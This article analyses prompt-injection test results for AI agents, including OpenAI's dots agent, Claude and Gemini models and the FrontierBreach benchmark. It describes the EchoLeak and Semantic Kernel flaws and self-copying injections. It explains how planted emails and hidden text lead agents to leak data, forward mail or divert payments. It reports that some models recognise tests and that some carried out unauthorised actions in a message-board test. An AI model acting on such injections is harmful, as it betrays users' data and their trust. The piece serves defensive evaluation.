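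Astra might have resisted more injections because it recognised the tests. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, its written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 8.83 per cent of runs, compared with 2.56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If recognition were equally common in the injection tests, and Astra resisted every attack it recognised as a test, its measured attack success rate would be less than a tenth too low. That is too small an error to explain a threefold or 18-fold improvement. But injection tests may be easier to recognise than ordinary coding tasks, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found a related problem, that its newer models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.

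Astra's figures may not hold for its successors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found some regressions in the GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injection, but these regressions show that a newer model can be easier to attack in some respects.

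### An agent that works unprompted

In late September OpenAI launched agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, works without being asked each time, and follows up by email, text message and Slack. That gives strangers many more chances to reach it with a planted instruction. A confirmation policy, written as instructions to the agent, specifies when it must stop and get the user's approval.

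In one test, each run delivered 500 simulated emails to the agent. A version of GPT-Red had written 166 attack emails with realistic sender identities, and the other 334 emails were harmless. The attacker had information about the confirmation policy, the task and the available tools. The attacks were designed to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails sent over 100 runs succeeded.

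In a second test, the attacker refined a single email, using the agent's responses and tool calls as feedback. The attacker sent each version to a copy of the agent that had not seen the earlier versions. Again, none of the 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such campaigns succeeded.

These are among the best published results for any agent, and the second test was adaptive. The emails within a run share an agent, an inbox and an attacker, so they are not independent trials. Counting runs or campaigns instead gives 100 trials in each test and an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the success rate, compared with about 0.02 per cent (three divided by 16,600) if each email counts as a trial. The campaigns were also short, at about 26 attempts each. Kurakin and colleagues' attack on Gemini 4 Argon more than doubled its success rate between 150 and 320 queries, so a short campaign can substantially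 understate the success rate.

Another weakness of the first test is that a third of the inbox was hostile. An agent that has already seen fifty suspicious emails may be warier of the next one than an agent seeing its first in a month. The second test avoids this by starting afresh each time. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the agent commonly flagged suspicious requests, withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the harmless emails the agent also flagged, and an agent that flagged all of them would have had the same perfect score.

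Human testers impersonated colleagues and online services in realistic workspaces filled with invented data. The agent resisted hidden instructions and attacks in attachments, and every attempt to get data sent from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. But the testers found problems with how it handled sensitive disclosures and when it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which mitigated the problems in the selected scenarios it retested.

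Some vulnerabilities remain. OpenAI considered the launch appropriate because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several applications, and were often hard to reproduce. OpenAI gives no success rate for the human testers, but the testers' findings show that the zeros in the automated tests were partly due to the limits of the automated attacker.

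One of the card's alignment tests is also, in effect, a test of indirect injection. While working on a browsing task, the model could come across a saved message board whose posts contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access, for example. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the specified unauthorised action 52 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Sol did so 11 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna never did. Astra tried to communicate with the board's apparent users in 27 per cent of those runs but went no further. When OpenAI repeated the test with dots, the agent never engaged with the board.

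GPT-6 Sol's 11 per cent shows that models released under one name can differ a lot. A company that chose Sol, the cheaper model, because of Astra's results would be relying on figures for a different product.

### Claude models and the outside tests

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which predates the current Claude releases, had one of the lowest attack success rates in any outside test. Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute, ran its Agent Red Teaming benchmark on the model in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the results, gives a success rate of 0.1 per cent for a single attempt, compared with about 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The rate was still near zero after 100 attempts.

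The result at 100 attempts is the more impressive of the two. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5 per cent of the time. A rate that stays near zero suggests that a few attacks or scenarios account for the rare successes and that repetition helps the attacker very little elsewhere. But with only 19 scenarios, even a perfect record would be consistent with such an attacker succeeding in up to about 15 per cent of similar scenarios.

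Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet on Gray Swan's external prompt injection benchmark. In wider tests of malicious attacks on agents, it found Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, scoring between the two on coding and computer use.

For coding, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 2.09 per cent. The headline numbers leave open whether these are shares of attempts or of scenarios, and the difference is enormous. If 0.41 per cent of scenarios fell within 200 attempts, the model was very hard to hijack. If 0.41 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the attempts were independent, the attacker could have succeeded at least once in as many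 as

$$1-(1-0.0041)^{200} \approx 56\%$$

of scenarios. The improvement over Opus 4.8 holds on either reading, as long as the two figures count the same thing.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, runs the same test on models from many developers. PromptArmor is a security vendor that shares its name with the filter described earlier, and it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. The company took tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional assignments, and added attacks based on those its researchers had found. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, planting ransomware and tampering with systems.

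Attacks succeeded in 34.9 per cent of cases across the first 21 models tested. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later, to 91.4 per cent for Grok 4.5. The low figures for the leading models are somewhat credible because a vendor with an interest in high figures published them.

The table brings the main results together. The margins are PromptArmor's 95 per cent intervals.

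| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct | Per query | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan arena attacks | Within 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan arena attacks | Within 15 | 27.0% |
| Dots | GPT-Red, 500-email inbox | 166 attack emails per run | 0 of 100 runs |
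| Dots | GPT-Red, refined email | About 26 per campaign | 0 of 100 campaigns |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude models of June 2026 | Adaptive coding attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | k = 5 | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | k = 5 | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | k = 5 | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | k = 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
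| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | k = 5 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |

The label k usually means the number of attempts, so the FrontierBreach rates shouldn't be compared with single-attempt rates. OpenAI says safeguards were on for Astra in the Gray Swan test, but doesn't say whether they were on for GPT-5.6 Sol in that test or for either model in the GPT-Red tests. Some of the improvement on Gray Swan's attacks may therefore come from filters and monitors around the model.

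The most reliable comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because three tests cover both. All three show a large improvement. The improvement is roughly similar in size on the two that use attacks from outside OpenAI, with a threefold fall on Gray Swan's attacks and a little over a fourfold fall on FrontierBreach.

FrontierBreach also allows comparisons between developers, since it ran every model at medium reasoning effort, but the top-ranked models have similar rates. All 22 published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which would mean 5 successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon, 9 against Argon, 16 against Astra and 21 against Claude Fable 5.2. A rough check is to compare the difference between two rates with its margin of error, which is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for independent rates with margins $a$ and $b$. Astra and Fable 5.2 are 2.4 points apart with a combined margin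 of 5.7, so the test doesn't show which is more resistant. Carbon and Fable 5.2 are 7.6 points apart with a combined margin of 4.7, which is a real difference on this set of attacks. If some of the 210 trials are repeats of the same case, all these margins are too narrow.

Newer models were not always more resistant. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had a rate of 10.0 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 50.0 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent for Kimi K3. A model's country of origin was also a poor guide to its resistance. The eight Chinese models had rates between 30.5 and 51.4 per cent, while the American models included both the best and the worst on the list.

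Most other pairs of figures in the table can't be compared. Mythos Preview's 0.1 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent both come from Gray Swan's tests, but from different benchmarks that allow different numbers of attempts. The zeros for dots are for an agent with its own confirmation policy, tested against an attacker that the agent's developer had trained.

The same model can have very different attack success rates in different tests. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4.3 per cent on FrontierBreach and 34 per cent against Google DeepMind's group of attacking agents. GLM-5.2, which had resisted all of CAISI's public attacks, had a rate of 39.0 per cent on FrontierBreach. A buyer who saw only the lower figure for either model would badly underestimate how often other attacks succeed.

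### Two flaws in released products

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws, is the best-known injection flaw in a released product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In Cross's general description, an attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden text. Copilot later processed the email in the background and sent out confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

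Aim Labs, the research group that reported the flaw in 2025, found that the email could get past Copilot's classifier for detecting injections, partly because its wording seemed to address a human reader. The attack then got around rules meant to stop Copilot's answers from sending data to outside addresses. Aim Labs showed that an outsider could extract company data, but no actual theft is known. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customer had been affected.

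Classifiers had also missed ordinary-looking injections in the adaptive tests. The rules on outgoing data were fixed checks, which work only if they cover every route data can take out of the system. Once the model follows an injection, an attacker needs only one uncovered route to get data out.

In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws, CVE-2026-25592 and CVE-2026-26030, in Semantic Kernel, a framework that developers use to connect models to tools. The framework translates a model's output into actions by other software. According to Cross, an injection could exploit this translation to run unauthorised code. The flaws were in the layer that should have prevented this, and model tests don't reach that layer.

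Developers repair such a flaw by changing the framework's code. Fine-tuning might make a hijack less likely, but a hijacked model would still have a route to the computer, so a model's resistance figure of 99.79 per cent can't be used as the figure for the product built around it. The disclosure shows what an attacker could have done, but it isn't evidence that anyone did it.

Injections that copy themselves are a further risk, so far seen only in tests. In an October 2026 report cited by Cross, the security company Adversa AI wrote that OpenAI's red team had found such injections in simulated environments. A hijacked agent pursued the attacker's goal and also copied the injection into its email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it.

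An injection with a low success rate can do more harm if hijacked agents pass it on. If one hijacked agent exposes $m$ others to the injection, and each has a chance $p$ of being hijacked, the expected number of new hijacks is $mp$. The injection can keep spreading if this is above 1. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, each hijacked agent would have to reach more than 500 others, while at 10 per cent it would have to reach more than ten. The average success rate may underestimate the spread, because an injection that has already hijacked one copy of a model will probably do better than average against other copies.

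### Measured weakness and recorded harm

Neither of these flaws came with a known victim, which fits OWASP's view that few clear cases reach the public record. It is tempting to conclude that the attacks rarely work in practice. But the number of recorded incidents depends on at least four quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = A \times p \times h \times r$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempted injections, $p$ the share that hijack the model, $h$ the share of hijacks that do harm, and $r$ the share of harmful cases that somebody notices, traces to an injection and makes public.

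Suppose a tenth of hijacks do harm and a tenth of the harmful cases become public. Ten recorded incidents could then result from 2,000 attempts with a success rate of 50 per cent, or from a million attempts with a success rate of 0.1 per cent. A low count would limit the success rate only if we also knew roughly how many attempts were made and what share of successes became public.

There may be few serious attempts, because older methods still work well and criminals have little reason to develop injections. Cross mentions Step Finance, which lost $40 million in January 2026 after attackers compromised executives' devices. The attack involved no AI agent.

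Many successful injections would also be hard to notice. EchoLeak needed no click, so a victim would have had nothing suspicious to remember. Cross points out that security monitoring usually looks for malicious requests going out, while injections arrive in material that the monitoring treats as harmless. Researchers have also used injections to corrupt an agent's long-term memory, where the damage can appear in a later session, long after the email or web page that caused it. In the earlier café example, a user who gets an unwanted recommendation may never suspect that anyone planted it.

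Finally, a hijack may do no harm. The agent may have no tool the attacker can use, or it may have to ask for confirmation before it pays or sends anything. Researchers may also report a flaw and the company may fix it before criminals find it, as seems to have happened with EchoLeak. OWASP credits developers' efforts, which could be working at any of these steps, but we can't tell which from the number of incidents.

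Cost estimates don't show how often injections succeed either. Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. Even if that is accurate, it is an average over only the breaches that happened and that somebody identified.

A success rate of 34 per cent in a test doesn't mean that a third of real attacks succeed, because most attackers lack the feedback and the knowledge of the user's task that a good automated search uses, and they make fewer attempts. The test rate shows what a capable attacker could do, and a company that gives an assistant access to its mail has to plan for that. Recorded incidents are a poorer guide for planning because they include only some of the attacks that people have tried, and attackers' behaviour can change quickly once somebody finds an attack worth the effort.

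Companies that run these assistants could narrow the gap themselves. OpenAI, for example, monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products for misaligned behaviour. A company with such records could randomly sample the outside text its agents had read, look for injections, and count how many had worked. That would estimate $p$ for the attackers its users actually face. To estimate how many successful injections its monitoring misses, the company could plant its own in test accounts and count how many of the resulting hijacks go undetected.
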